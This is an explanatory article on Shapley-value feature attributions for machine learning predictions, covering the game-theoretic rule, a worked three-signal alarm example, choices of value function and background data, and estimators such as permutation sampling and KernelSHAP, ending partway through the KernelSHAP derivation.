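# Shapley-value attributions for machine learning predictions: computing them, testing their faithfulness, and trading generality against precision

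## How Shapley values divide a prediction among features

A Shapley-value attribution divides one prediction of a machine learning model among the inputs behind it. Each input gets a number, which is positive if the input raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. The rule for dividing the prediction comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who gain by acting together might share the proceeds. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953, and it reached machine learning about half a century later. Most users now know it through SHAP, a family of methods and software that appeared in 2017.

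People want such lists because the most accurate models are often the hardest to interpret. A deep neural network or a large collection of decision trees performs too many operations for anyone to trace the reasons for a prediction, yet regulators increasingly expect reasons. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, cite as examples the European Union's data protection regulation and the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they turn down.

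### From a game to a model

We can treat the model as a prediction function f that takes an input x and returns a number f(x), often the probability that x belongs to some class. The items that make up x are its features, such as a passenger's sex, the size of a loan, or a word in a review. An explanation is local if it concerns f(x) for one particular x and may not hold for other inputs. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) begins with a passenger on the Titanic to whom a simple model gives a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. She was a woman, an adult, and travelling third class. Her sex raised the figure, her class lowered it, and her age lowered it slightly. An attribution gives each of these three features a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction.

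In a model that adds up its features, each feature's attribution is easy to find because each contributes separately to the total. But if two features together produce an effect that neither produces alone, arithmetic does not determine how much of that effect to attribute to each.

Game theorists had already studied this problem with people in place of features. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) uses the example of a market in gloves. One person owns a left glove, and two others own a right glove each. A pair is worth a dollar and an odd glove is worth nothing, so the three can make one dollar together. To split it, Shapley imagines the players arriving in a random order and credits each with the increase in the group's earnings when that player arrives. The owner of the left glove completes a pair unless she arrives first, so her average share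 is two thirds of a dollar. Each owner of a right glove completes a pair only by arriving right after her and before the other right-glove owner, which happens in one of the six possible orders, so each gets a sixth of a dollar.

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a value v(S) to every coalition (subset of players) S. For a prediction, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known.

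A trained model usually has no output for a subset of features, because f expects a value in every slot. As Chen and colleagues stress, the model is therefore not yet a game. Somebody has to choose a value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent. Štrumbelj and Kononenko averaged the model's output over all possible values of the missing features, treating each as equally likely. Other value functions replace the missing features with values from real records or from a single reference input, and they can produce different attributions for the same prediction.

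### The calculation on a three-signal alarm

An alarm with three yes/no signals, A, B and C, can illustrate the whole calculation. It outputs 1 when A and B are both on or when C is on, and 0 otherwise. All eight combinations of signals are equally likely. The input to explain is A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, for which the alarm outputs 1. Removed signals are filled in at random, so v(S) is the share of inputs with output 1 among those that match this input on the signals in S.

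| Signals known | Matching inputs | Of these, alarm sounds for | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 0.625 |
| A = 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| B = 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| C = 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A = 1, C = 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B = 1, C = 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who knows nothing about the signals should expect an output of 0.625. The actual output is 1, so the attribution has to account for the difference of 0.375.

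Shapley's rule gives feature i the number

φᵢ = Σ w(S) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves i out, and |S| is the number of features in S. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the marginal contribution of i to S: how far the output moves when i becomes known and the features in S already are. With three features the weight w(S) is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one feature, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other features. For signal A, then:

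φ(A) = 1/3 · (0.75 − 0.625) + 1/6 · (1 − 0.75) + 1/6 · (0.5 − 0.25) + 1/3 · (1 − 0.5) = 0.292

The weights look arbitrary until one counts orderings. Reveal the features one at a time, in some order, and note how far the output moves at each step. Among the n! possible orderings, exactly |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! place the members of S, and nothing else, ahead of i. So the weighted sum over coalitions is the same number as a plain average over orderings:

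φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ (v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ))

The sum runs over all n! orderings of the features, and Pᵢ is the set of features that come before i in each ordering. The calculation is the same as in the glove market, with features arriving instead of traders. The alarm example has six orderings.

| Order of reveal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.125 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
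| B, A, C | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| C, A, B | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.375 |
| C, B, A | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.375 |
| Average | 0.292 | 0.292 | −0.208 |

Every row adds up to 0.375, so the averages do too: 0.292 + 0.292 − 0.208 = 1 − 0.625, up to rounding. C's average is negative because signal C is off in this input, and learning that it is off makes an alarm less likely unless A and B already determine the output. C therefore contributes nothing in the two orderings where it comes last and lowers the expected output in the other four.

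### What the rule guarantees

There are infinitely many ways to divide 0.375 among three signals. The argument for Shapley's is that it is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) states four such conditions.

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole amount, v(N) − v(∅), with nothing left over. (Textbooks set v(∅) to zero. For a model it is the average output, and one subtracts it.)
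- Symmetry: if adding i and adding j have the same effect on every coalition that contains neither, then i and j receive equal attributions.
- Dummy, or null player: a feature that changes the value of no coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution in it is the sum of its attributions in the two. With random filling, this means that a model which adds the outputs of two smaller models inherits the sum of their attributions.

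Together, these conditions determine the alarm's attributions without a table of orderings. The alarm is the sum of two simpler models. The first outputs 1 whenever C is on. The second outputs 1 only when A and B are on and C is off, which is the one case the first misses. In the first model, A and B are dummies and receive zero, so by efficiency C receives the whole change from the average output of 0.5 to the actual output of 0, which is −0.5. In the second model, the average output is 1/8 and the actual output is 1. The three signals are interchangeable at this input because the output is 1 only if each has its current value, so symmetry splits the difference of 7/8 into three equal shares of 0.292. Linearity then adds the results from the two models, giving 0.292 for A, 0.292 for B and 0.292 − 0.5 = −0.208 for C.

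Linearity is probably the hardest of the four conditions to motivate. Efficiency, symmetry and the dummy condition all sound like fairness, but it is less obvious why a fair division of the sum of two games should equal the sum of their separate divisions. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, use a different list, which the economist Peyton Young had shown in 1985 to single out the same rule. It keeps efficiency and symmetry but replaces linearity and the dummy condition with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition under one model as under another, its attribution under the first must be at least as large. Someone comparing two versions of a model would want this property.

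All these proofs take v as given. They show that there is only one acceptable way to divide the values of a given game, but they don't show whether the game describes the model sensibly. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a published attribution means little unless those assumptions are stated with it.

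### From Shapley to SHAP

Economists had used Shapley's rule for decades before statisticians took it up. In 2001 Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin applied it to linear regression with correlated features, where ordinary coefficients are hard to interpret. They retrained the model on every subset of the features, which soon becomes impractical because twenty features have more than a million subsets.

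Štrumbelj and Kononenko arrived at the rule by addressing a fault in earlier explanation methods, which removed one feature at a time and recorded how far the prediction moved. In the expression "1 OR 1", hiding either value alone leaves the result certain to be 1, so these methods give neither value any credit. Considering all coalitions fixes this. The chance of a 1 is 3/4 with both values hidden and 1 with either known, and the two values split the difference of 1/4 equally, receiving 1/8 each. The same fault appears in milder form in the alarm example, where removing signals one at a time from the full input gives 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. These add up to 1, but the amount to explain is 0.375.

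They supposed that every subset of features might contribute an interaction of its own, beyond what its smaller subsets contribute, and divided each interaction equally among the features in it. They then proved that the resulting totals are Shapley values, without having started from the axioms. Their earlier work had retrained the model, but here they filled in missing features with random values, so the method needed only the inputs and outputs of a trained model. They estimated the average by sampling.

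Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the approach SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. They observed that six existing methods, including LIME, all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They proved that within this form only Shapley values satisfy three properties. Local accuracy is the same property as efficiency. Missingness gives zero to features absent from the input. Consistency is their name for monotonicity, though other researchers use the word for something quite different. For the value function they chose the model's expected output given the known features, which in practice they often approximated by treating the features as independent.

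The paper also tested whether people find the division natural. In one task, participants divided the earnings of three men who together received a dollar for each question their best scorer answered correctly. The men got five, four and no questions right, so they earned $5. Shapley's rule gives them $3, $2 and nothing. In this task and a similar one about medical symptoms, Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with the rival methods. The samples were small, 52 and 30 people, and the games were simple enough to keep in mind. The result supports the rule as a notion of fair credit, but it is weak evidence that an attribution helps anyone understand a model with hundreds of features.

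Researchers usually compare Shapley values with two other methods. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of them, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the model f around one input. LIME makes many copies of the input with some parts switched off, records f's output for each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original when fitting the linear model. The fitted coefficients are the explanation. A regression of this kind returns Shapley values under one particular choice of weights, but not under the weights LIME uses.

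*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced the list of weights with an if-then rule. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the input, under which the model nearly always gives the same prediction when the other features vary. Among the rules that meet a chosen threshold for how often the prediction stays the same, such as 95%, the method prefers the one that applies to the most inputs. For the alarm, "A and B are on" is an anchor because the output is then 1 whatever the value of C.

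### Four questions about one attribution

A reader handed the numbers 0.292, 0.292 and −0.208 might ask whether they are "right", and could mean any of four things.

One worry is whether the Shapley values were computed accurately. The alarm has few enough signals to compute them exactly, giving 7/24 each for A and B and −5/24 for C. With thirty features there are over a billion coalitions, so software usually samples them, which introduces estimation error. Someone who sampled only the two orderings that begin with A would report 0.125 for A, less than half its true value. More computation fixes this problem but doesn't address the other three worries.

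Precision measures how often inputs that match an explanation get the same prediction as the input being explained. If we shorten the attribution to its two largest entries, "A and B are on", both matching inputs set off the alarm. If we shorten it further to "A is on", only three of the four matching inputs do. Precision falls even though the underlying Shapley values are exact in both cases.

An explanation's generality is the range of inputs it applies to. The alarm sounds for five inputs, but the explanation does not apply to three of them because A and B are not both on. Even where it seems to apply, the attribution can change. When C is also on, the alarm still sounds, but A and B now receive 0.083 each and C receives 0.208. A list of weights does not show where it stops applying, and Ribeiro and colleagues saw a practical danger in this. The word "not" counts in favour of a positive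 verdict in "not bad", and a reader who assumes it does the same in "not good" will predict the model's behaviour wrongly.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, even when the model is wrong about the world. Štrumbelj and Kononenko let a neural network overfit data that contained no pattern, and held that an explanation should still show what the network had learned, however useless. Judging faithfulness requires a stated test, and reasonable tests can disagree. In the alarm example, C has an attribution of −0.208, yet turning C on at this input changes nothing because A and B already keep the output at 1. A test that alters only C will therefore show no effect and give the attribution a lower score, while a test that also hides A or B will show that C matters.

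## Choosing what it means to remove a feature

The Shapley formula takes the values v(S) as given. For the three-signal alarm, we computed them by filling in unknown signals at random. If we instead treat unknown signals as off, then for the same input, A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the alarm outputs 1 for the two coalitions that contain both A and B, and 0 for the other six. In any ordering, whichever of A and B comes later raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.5. C gets 0 because it is already off in the input, so removing it changes nothing. Random filling gave 0.292, 0.292 and −0.208 for the same model, input and formula, and both sets of attributions meet all four of Shapley's conditions.

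Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this variety makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a defence of any particular attribution. They also found that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to omit symmetry as redundant from the version of the theorem published with SHAP. A rule that always reveals the features in one fixed order also has local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but its attributions differ from Shapley's. The theorem holds once symmetry is restored.

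### Four value functions

Let x be the input to explain, S the known features and R the remaining ones. x_S denotes the input's values for the known features, X is a record drawn at random, and E is an average over such draws. Researchers mostly use one of four definitions of removing the features in R.

| Version | v(S) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | f(x_S, b_R), where b is a fixed reference input | Why this output, compared with the output for b? |
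| Marginal (interventional) | E[f(x_S, X_R)], drawing X_R without regard to x_S | How does the output depend on the values fed into the model? |
| Conditional (observational) | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | How much does learning each value change the output one should expect? |
| Causal | E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)] | How would the output change if someone set each feature to this value in the world? |

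The baseline version needs only one model run per coalition and no averaging, but its attributions depend on the choice of baseline b. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zeros as the baseline. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1, even though the two models are equivalent. Using average values as the baseline avoids this problem, but the average for gender can fall between 0 and 1, a value no record has.

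The marginal version replaces the single reference input with many and averages the results. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that its attributions equal the average of the baseline attributions. The alarm has only eight possible reference inputs, so we can check this by hand.

| Reference input (A, B, C) | Its output | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
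| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.667 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.292 | 0.292 | −0.208 |

The conditional version also averages, but only over records that agree with the input on the known features. If the features are independent, knowing some of them gives no information about the rest, so the marginal and conditional versions are the same. This is true for the alarm when all eight inputs are equally likely.

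The causal version uses the do-operator, Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable by intervention instead of observing it. A cold day is evidence of winter, but cooling a street would not change the season. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) uses this difference to split each feature's contribution into two effects. The direct effect is the change in the model's output when the feature is set to its value but the distribution of the other unknown features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when setting the feature also changes that distribution.

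Their example is a model f = βx₂ that ignores x₁, where the average of x₂ given x₁ is αx₁ and both features average zero overall. The marginal version attributes nothing to x₁ and all of βx₂ to x₂, because it includes only direct effects. The conditional version attributes ½αβx₁ to x₁ and the rest to x₂, regardless of why the features are correlated. The causal version agrees with the conditional one if x₁ influences x₂, and with the marginal one if x₂ influences x₁ or a third factor influences both.

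Heskes and colleagues apply this to a model of bicycle rentals in which season affects temperature and temperature affects the prediction. With the marginal version, a 13-degree day gets the same explanation in autumn and winter, even though 13 degrees is unusually warm for winter. A related proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, counts only the orderings in which causes come before their effects. This gives season all the credit for the indirect effect, but it gives up symmetry. For a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two signals is on, declaring that the first signal precedes the second changes the attributions from ¼ each to 0 and ½, even if the first has no influence on the second.

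The causal version requires knowing which features influence which others, and in most applications nobody knows this. The term "interventional" can also cause confusion. Most researchers use it for the marginal version, meaning an intervention on the numbers fed into the model, but Pliatsika, in *We need to explain our explanations*, uses it for the causal version. The formula is therefore a more reliable way than the name to tell which version is meant.

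### An unused signal that receives credit

Suppose signal B always copies A, A and C are independent and each on half the time, and the model is "A or C", so it no longer uses B. For the input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the marginal and conditional value functions are as follows.

| Signals known | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B = 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
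| C = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 1, C = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B = 1, C = 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where B is known and A is not. Knowing that B is on lets us infer that A is on too, and the conditional version includes that inference. It attributes 0.167 to A, 0.167 to B and −0.083 to C, while the marginal version attributes 0.375, 0 and −0.125. Both sets add up to 0.25, the difference between the output and its average.

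In the same setting, the original alarm, "(A and B) or C", agrees with "A or C" on every input that can occur, because B always equals A. The conditional version therefore gives both models the same attributions. The marginal version gives them different attributions, because it also evaluates inputs with A on and B off, where the two models can disagree. Its attributions for the original alarm are 0.208, 0.208 and −0.167.

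The causal version depends on whether A drives B or B drives A. If B is a relay driven by A, setting B by hand doesn't change A, and for "A or C" the result matches the marginal one. If B drives A, setting B also changes A, and the result matches the conditional one.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gave this dispute its usual name. It argues that marginal values are true to the model, conditional values are true to the data, and the right choice depends on the application.

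The case for the marginal version is clearest when the model ignores a feature. Merrick and Taly imagine a system that recommends movers to a removal company and approves every man. In their data, 90% of applicants are men and every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, the conditional version gives sex and lifting 0.05 each, which makes a rule based entirely on sex look half as biased as it is. The marginal version gives 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting.

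Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite mistake, in which an auditor sees credit assigned to a prohibited feature and wrongly concludes that the model uses it. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional version still assigned credit to the other seven.

Chen and colleagues' 2020 paper includes a similar example with health survey data from 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the features being explained but not to the model, the conditional version gave it credit and reduced the shares of the others. An analyst can therefore change a conditional attribution by adding a column that the model doesn't use.

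The marginal version can mix feature values that don't belong together. For example, it may give a credit model the record of a 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience. No such person appears in the training data, so the model's output may be arbitrary, but it still enters the average. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (2024) estimates how often this happens, using a classifier trained to tell real records from artificial mixtures. The classifier flagged 54% of the marginal version's inputs as unrealistic in a bicycle-rental dataset and 45% in a census dataset. Filling in removed features with random values from a uniform distribution raised those rates to 87% and 90%. The exact rates depend on the classifier and its threshold, but unrealistic inputs are clearly common. Someone can also exploit them by building a model that behaves differently on such inputs,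 which makes its attributions misleading.

Defenders of the marginal version answer that the thing being explained is an algorithm, whose inputs are numbers in a computer. Anyone can change one of those numbers without changing the others, however strongly the quantities they represent are correlated in the world. Heskes and colleagues trace this argument to Dominik Janzing and colleagues. It is persuasive if the question is what the algorithm computes, but less so if the reader wants to know how the model behaves on the cases it will receive in practice.

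Chen and colleagues ran one experiment for each side. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set up to ten of them to their average values in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal attribution of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its coefficient and μᵢ its average, and the score falls by exactly this amount when the feature is set to its average. Tests of faithfulness often favour attributions that use the same removal rule as the test.

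In the second experiment, the researchers took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, so the correct genes were known independently. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional attribution recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attribution, because conditional attribution shares credit with genes the Lasso had dropped.

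But replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, also helped the marginal version recover more of the true genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation. The conditional version therefore has an advantage when researchers want to learn about the world from a model they cannot change. Researchers who are free to choose the model can get some of the same benefit with less computation.

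Much of the argument about fairness comes from confusing two questions an auditor may ask: whether the model uses an applicant's sex directly, and whether its outputs reflect sex through other features. Marginal Shapley values suit the first question and conditional Shapley values suit the second, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also reveal proxies for a protected trait.

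Some researchers doubt that choosing the right way to remove a feature is enough to fix Shapley-value explanations. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that these explanations generally fail to serve their purpose and advises against them outside narrow settings with a clear interpretation. The field also hasn't settled on a default way to remove features, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

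### The background data and the output to explain

Even after choosing the marginal version, an analyst has to decide which records to draw from, and the choice changes the attributions. In the table of reference inputs for the alarm, averaging only the three rows in which the alarm is silent gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which explains why the alarm sounded when it might have stayed silent. Averaging the five rows in which it sounds gives 0.167, 0.167 and −0.333. These values sum to zero because they compare this alarm with other alarms, and C's is the largest in magnitude because most of the others had C on.

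Attributions add up to f(x) minus the average prediction over the background data, so changing the background shifts their total by the difference between the two averages. The attributions of individual features can change by much more than this and can even change sign.

Feature values that are common in the background data also get little credit. Merrick and Taly's second hiring model approves only men who lift well, so it treats the two features alike. But the marginal version gives 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting well, because nearly all the applicants in the background data are men and only half lift well. Drawing both values uniformly gives 0.375 each, but in a larger model this would include many irrelevant and unrealistic cases.

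For practical reasons, software often uses a small random sample as the background, which can unintentionally change the result. Pliatsika explained the same neural network and handwritten digits with two random samples of 100 background images, and different pixels appeared important. In their survey, Chen and colleagues recommend clustering the data when only a few background records can be used, so that the sample covers the whole range.

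The analyst must also choose which output to explain. For a classifier, this could be a probability p, its log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), or a label such as "approve". For example, a logistic model might have log-odds of −1 for the baseline and approve whenever p exceeds 0.5. Feature X adds 2 to the log-odds, and feature Y adds 6.

| Output explained | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.234 | 0.496 |
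| Label (approve = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the log-odds scale, each feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other's value. Probabilities flatten out near 1, so Y's share is only about twice X's, down from three times on the log-odds scale. For the label, the two shares are equal because either feature is enough for approval. Log-odds therefore suit someone inspecting how a logistic model works, while probabilities are easier to communicate. The label matters most to the person receiving the decision, but it doesn't show how close the decision was.

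Pliatsika combines both choices in an invented audition with the outcomes "no", "maybe" and "yes". For a woman who receives "no", muscle mass has the largest attribution when the whole population is the background and the model's ordinary output is explained. To find out why she didn't get a "maybe", Pliatsika instead explains whether the output is "maybe" and uses only people who received that outcome as background. Muscle mass then contributes nothing, and her gender is the main reason. This matches the simulation's rules, under which a man with her measurements would have received a "maybe".

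### Estimating a conditional average

The marginal version needs only a set of records to sample from. For each coalition of features, the conditional version needs the average output among records that match the input on those features, and such records may not exist. Chen and colleagues' survey gives the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which perhaps one person in a dataset has. If every value in the input is unique, no other record matches it on any feature. The first feature revealed in each ordering then gets the whole difference between the model's output for the input and the average output, so all features get equal attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would make the attributions equal for all ten features.

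Every practical method therefore has to use records that don't match exactly. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares six classes of method.

- Independence methods ignore the known values and fill in the rest from random records, which amounts to using the marginal version as an approximation.
- Empirical methods give more weight to training records that are close to the input on the known features.
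- Parametric methods assume a family of distributions, such as the multivariate normal, and calculate the distribution of the missing features from it.
- Generative methods train a model to produce plausible missing values. One uses decision trees and another a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct hidden parts of a record.
- Separate regression fits a new model for each coalition, predicting f's output from the known features alone. This works because the prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the conditional average.
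- Surrogate regression fits one such model for all coalitions and tells it which features are hidden.

(Software for tree models also offers a path-dependent rule, which approximates the conditional version from the structure of the trees.)

Olsen and colleagues first simulated eight normally distributed features, which let them calculate the true attributions, and varied the correlation between the features. Parametric methods that assumed the right distribution were usually the most accurate. Generative methods generally came second at low and moderate correlation, while separate regression improved as correlation rose. The independence method did well with uncorrelated features and was often the worst with highly correlated ones. When the features followed a skewed distribution, methods that assumed a normal one lost their advantage.

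The true attributions are unknown for real data, so Olsen and colleagues measured the mean squared gap between f(x) and the estimated v(S) over all coalitions except the empty and full ones. A lower score is better, but even a perfect estimator would not reach zero, so the scores are useful only for ranking methods on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Features | Mean absolute correlation | Independence | Best score | Best method |
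|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (continuous features) | 7 | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.169 | projection pursuit and neural surrogate (tied) |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.126 | three separate regressions (tied) |
| Red wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.071 | separate random forests |
| Census income | 14 | 0.06 (continuous features) | 0.041 | 0.026 | separate boosted trees |

The best regression methods tended to resemble the model they were explaining. Projection pursuit, a flexible regression on weighted sums of features, worked well for a projection pursuit model, as did random forests for a random forest. The parametric methods did worse, except on the diabetes data, whose distribution is roughly normal.

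Accurate methods can require a lot of computation. In one simulation, the normal-distribution method took about nine seconds of processor time per explanation. Separate projection pursuit regressions took under two minutes to train and then explained 250 predictions in half a second. But separate regression needs 2ⁿ − 2 models for n features, or 16,382 for the census data's 14 features. Training random forests on that data took 98 days of processor time. None of the datasets had more than 14 features, so the rankings are weak evidence about models with hundreds of features.

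### Two sources of error

The 2024 error analysis explains why no estimator wins everywhere. It splits the error in an attribution into two parts:

φ(estimate) − φ(truth) = [φ(estimate) − φ(limit)] + [φ(limit) − φ(truth)]

Here "limit" is what the same estimator would give with unlimited data. The first bracket is observation bias, which comes from having too few records. The second is structural bias, which comes from false assumptions and remains no matter how many records one collects. Stronger assumptions often reduce observation bias but increase structural bias.

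A large observation bias makes an explanation over-informative, meaning it may credit noise. In the paper's example, a feature has no bearing on the output but takes an extreme value in one record out of 100. Exact matching on that value finds only that record, so the feature gets half the credit for that record's prediction. A large structural bias makes an explanation under-informative, meaning it misses real connections between features. When B copies A in the alarm example, B's marginal value is 0 but its conditional value is 0.167, and more data will never close that gap.

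Both problems appeared in the paper's experiments on the bicycle and census data. Methods that assumed independence gave very different scores to two features with a correlation of 0.99. A neural surrogate, which estimates the conditional average, gave them similar scores. But it also gave high importance to an added noise feature whenever that feature took a rare value, even after training on all the available records.

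This analysis treats the conditional attribution as the truth. For someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses, B's attribution of 0 is correct, and the "structural bias" is only its distance from the conditional attribution, which answers a different question.

### Matching the choice to the purpose

If the features are close to independent, the marginal and conditional versions nearly agree, and the marginal version is simpler to compute. Otherwise, the choice has to depend on what the attributions are for.

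| Purpose | Value function | Background and output |
|---|---|---|
| Debug a model or check which inputs it uses | Marginal | Records from the population it serves; log-odds for a logistic model |
| Explain a refusal to an applicant | Marginal or baseline | Accepted applicants; the probability or the decision |
| Compare two particular cases | Baseline | The other case as the reference input |
| Find out whether outputs reflect a protected trait indirectly | Conditional | The full population, with a check on the estimator |
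| Look for patterns in nature | Conditional, or marginal with a model that spreads weight over correlated features | The study data |
| Judge the effect of changing something in the world | Causal | A defensible account of what influences what |

To explain a refusal to an applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference input that shares the applicant's age and other fixed traits. Those traits then get no credit, so the explanation focuses on what the applicant could change.

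When features are strongly correlated, both the marginal and the conditional attributions are worth computing if time allows. A feature with a marginal attribution of zero and a large conditional one, like B in the example, gets its credit entirely through other features. Another option is to treat closely related measurements, such as the two blood pressure readings, as a single feature and fill them in together. This avoids impossible pairs of readings and the need to divide credit between them.

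Pliatsika proposes publishing these choices with the result on a short card. The card lists the purpose, the input and model, the output being explained, the background data, any grouping of features, the rule for filling in missing values, and the approximation method.

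## Estimating the values for any model

Once an analyst has chosen a value function, the rest is arithmetic, but the Shapley formula uses the values of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n features. The alarm, with 3 features, has 8 coalitions. A model with 16 features has 65,536, and one with 101 features has about 2.5 × 10³⁰. If the model's structure is unknown, an analyst can't safely skip any of them, because every coalition's value has some weight in every feature's attribution.

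A single coalition value can also take many model runs, such as 50 for the marginal version with 50 background records. Researchers therefore compare estimators by the number of coalition values they evaluate. Each evaluation is called a query, and the number of queries allowed is the budget, m.

Some kinds of model allow faster computation, and decision trees have fast exact algorithms. The estimators below assume nothing about the model and only query it. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that such estimators are more flexible than those built for one kind of model, but they are slower and their estimates vary from run to run.

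### Sampling orderings

The simplest estimator, permutation sampling, averages each feature's contributions over randomly drawn orderings instead of all n! orderings. Javier Castro and colleagues described it in 2009. Each ordering requires querying n − 1 partial coalitions, and all orderings share the empty and full coalitions, so 100 orderings of 30 features take about 2,900 queries. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated runs would approach the exact value. Its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orderings, so halving the error takes four times as many queries.

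For signal C of the alarm, the six orderings give −0.375 twice, −0.25 twice and 0 twice. Their mean, −0.208, is the exact Shapley value. Their standard deviation is 0.156, so an estimate from one ordering is typically off by about three quarters of the exact value.

A small change helps a great deal. Whenever the estimator draws an ordering, it also uses the reverse of that ordering.

| Ordering and its reverse | C's two contributions | Average |
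|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and C, B, A | 0 and −0.375 | −0.1875 |
| A, C, B and B, C, A | −0.25 and −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B, A, C and C, A, B | 0 and −0.375 | −0.1875 |

The mean is still −0.208, but the standard deviation of the averages is 0.029. Averaging two independent orderings takes the same amount of computation and would give a standard deviation of 0.110, so pairing reduces the variance by a factor of about 14 here.

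Permutation sampling still makes poor use of its queries, because each coalition's value enters the estimates of at most two features, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) discusses an alternative called maximum sample reuse, which rearranges the Shapley formula so that each coalition's value enters every feature's estimate, with a plus sign for features in the coalition and a minus sign for the rest. These estimates are noisier because they rely on large positive and negative terms cancelling over a random sample, whereas permutation sampling subtracts the values of neighbouring coalitions, which are usually similar. Adding 100 to every value in the alarm's table, for example, would change no marginal contribution but would make the estimates from maximum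 sample reuse far more erratic.

### A regression whose coefficients are Shapley values

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, also uses each query for every feature, but with much less noise. It assigns a number xᵢ to each feature and predicts that knowing the features in S moves the output by the sum of their numbers. It then looks for the numbers that minimise

Σ k(S) · (v(S) − v(∅) − Σ xᵢ)²

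where the outer sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and full ones, and the inner sum runs over the features in S. The numbers must add up to v(N) − v(∅), which guarantees efficiency. The weight of a coalition with s features is

k(S) = 1 / [(n choose s) · s · (n − s)]

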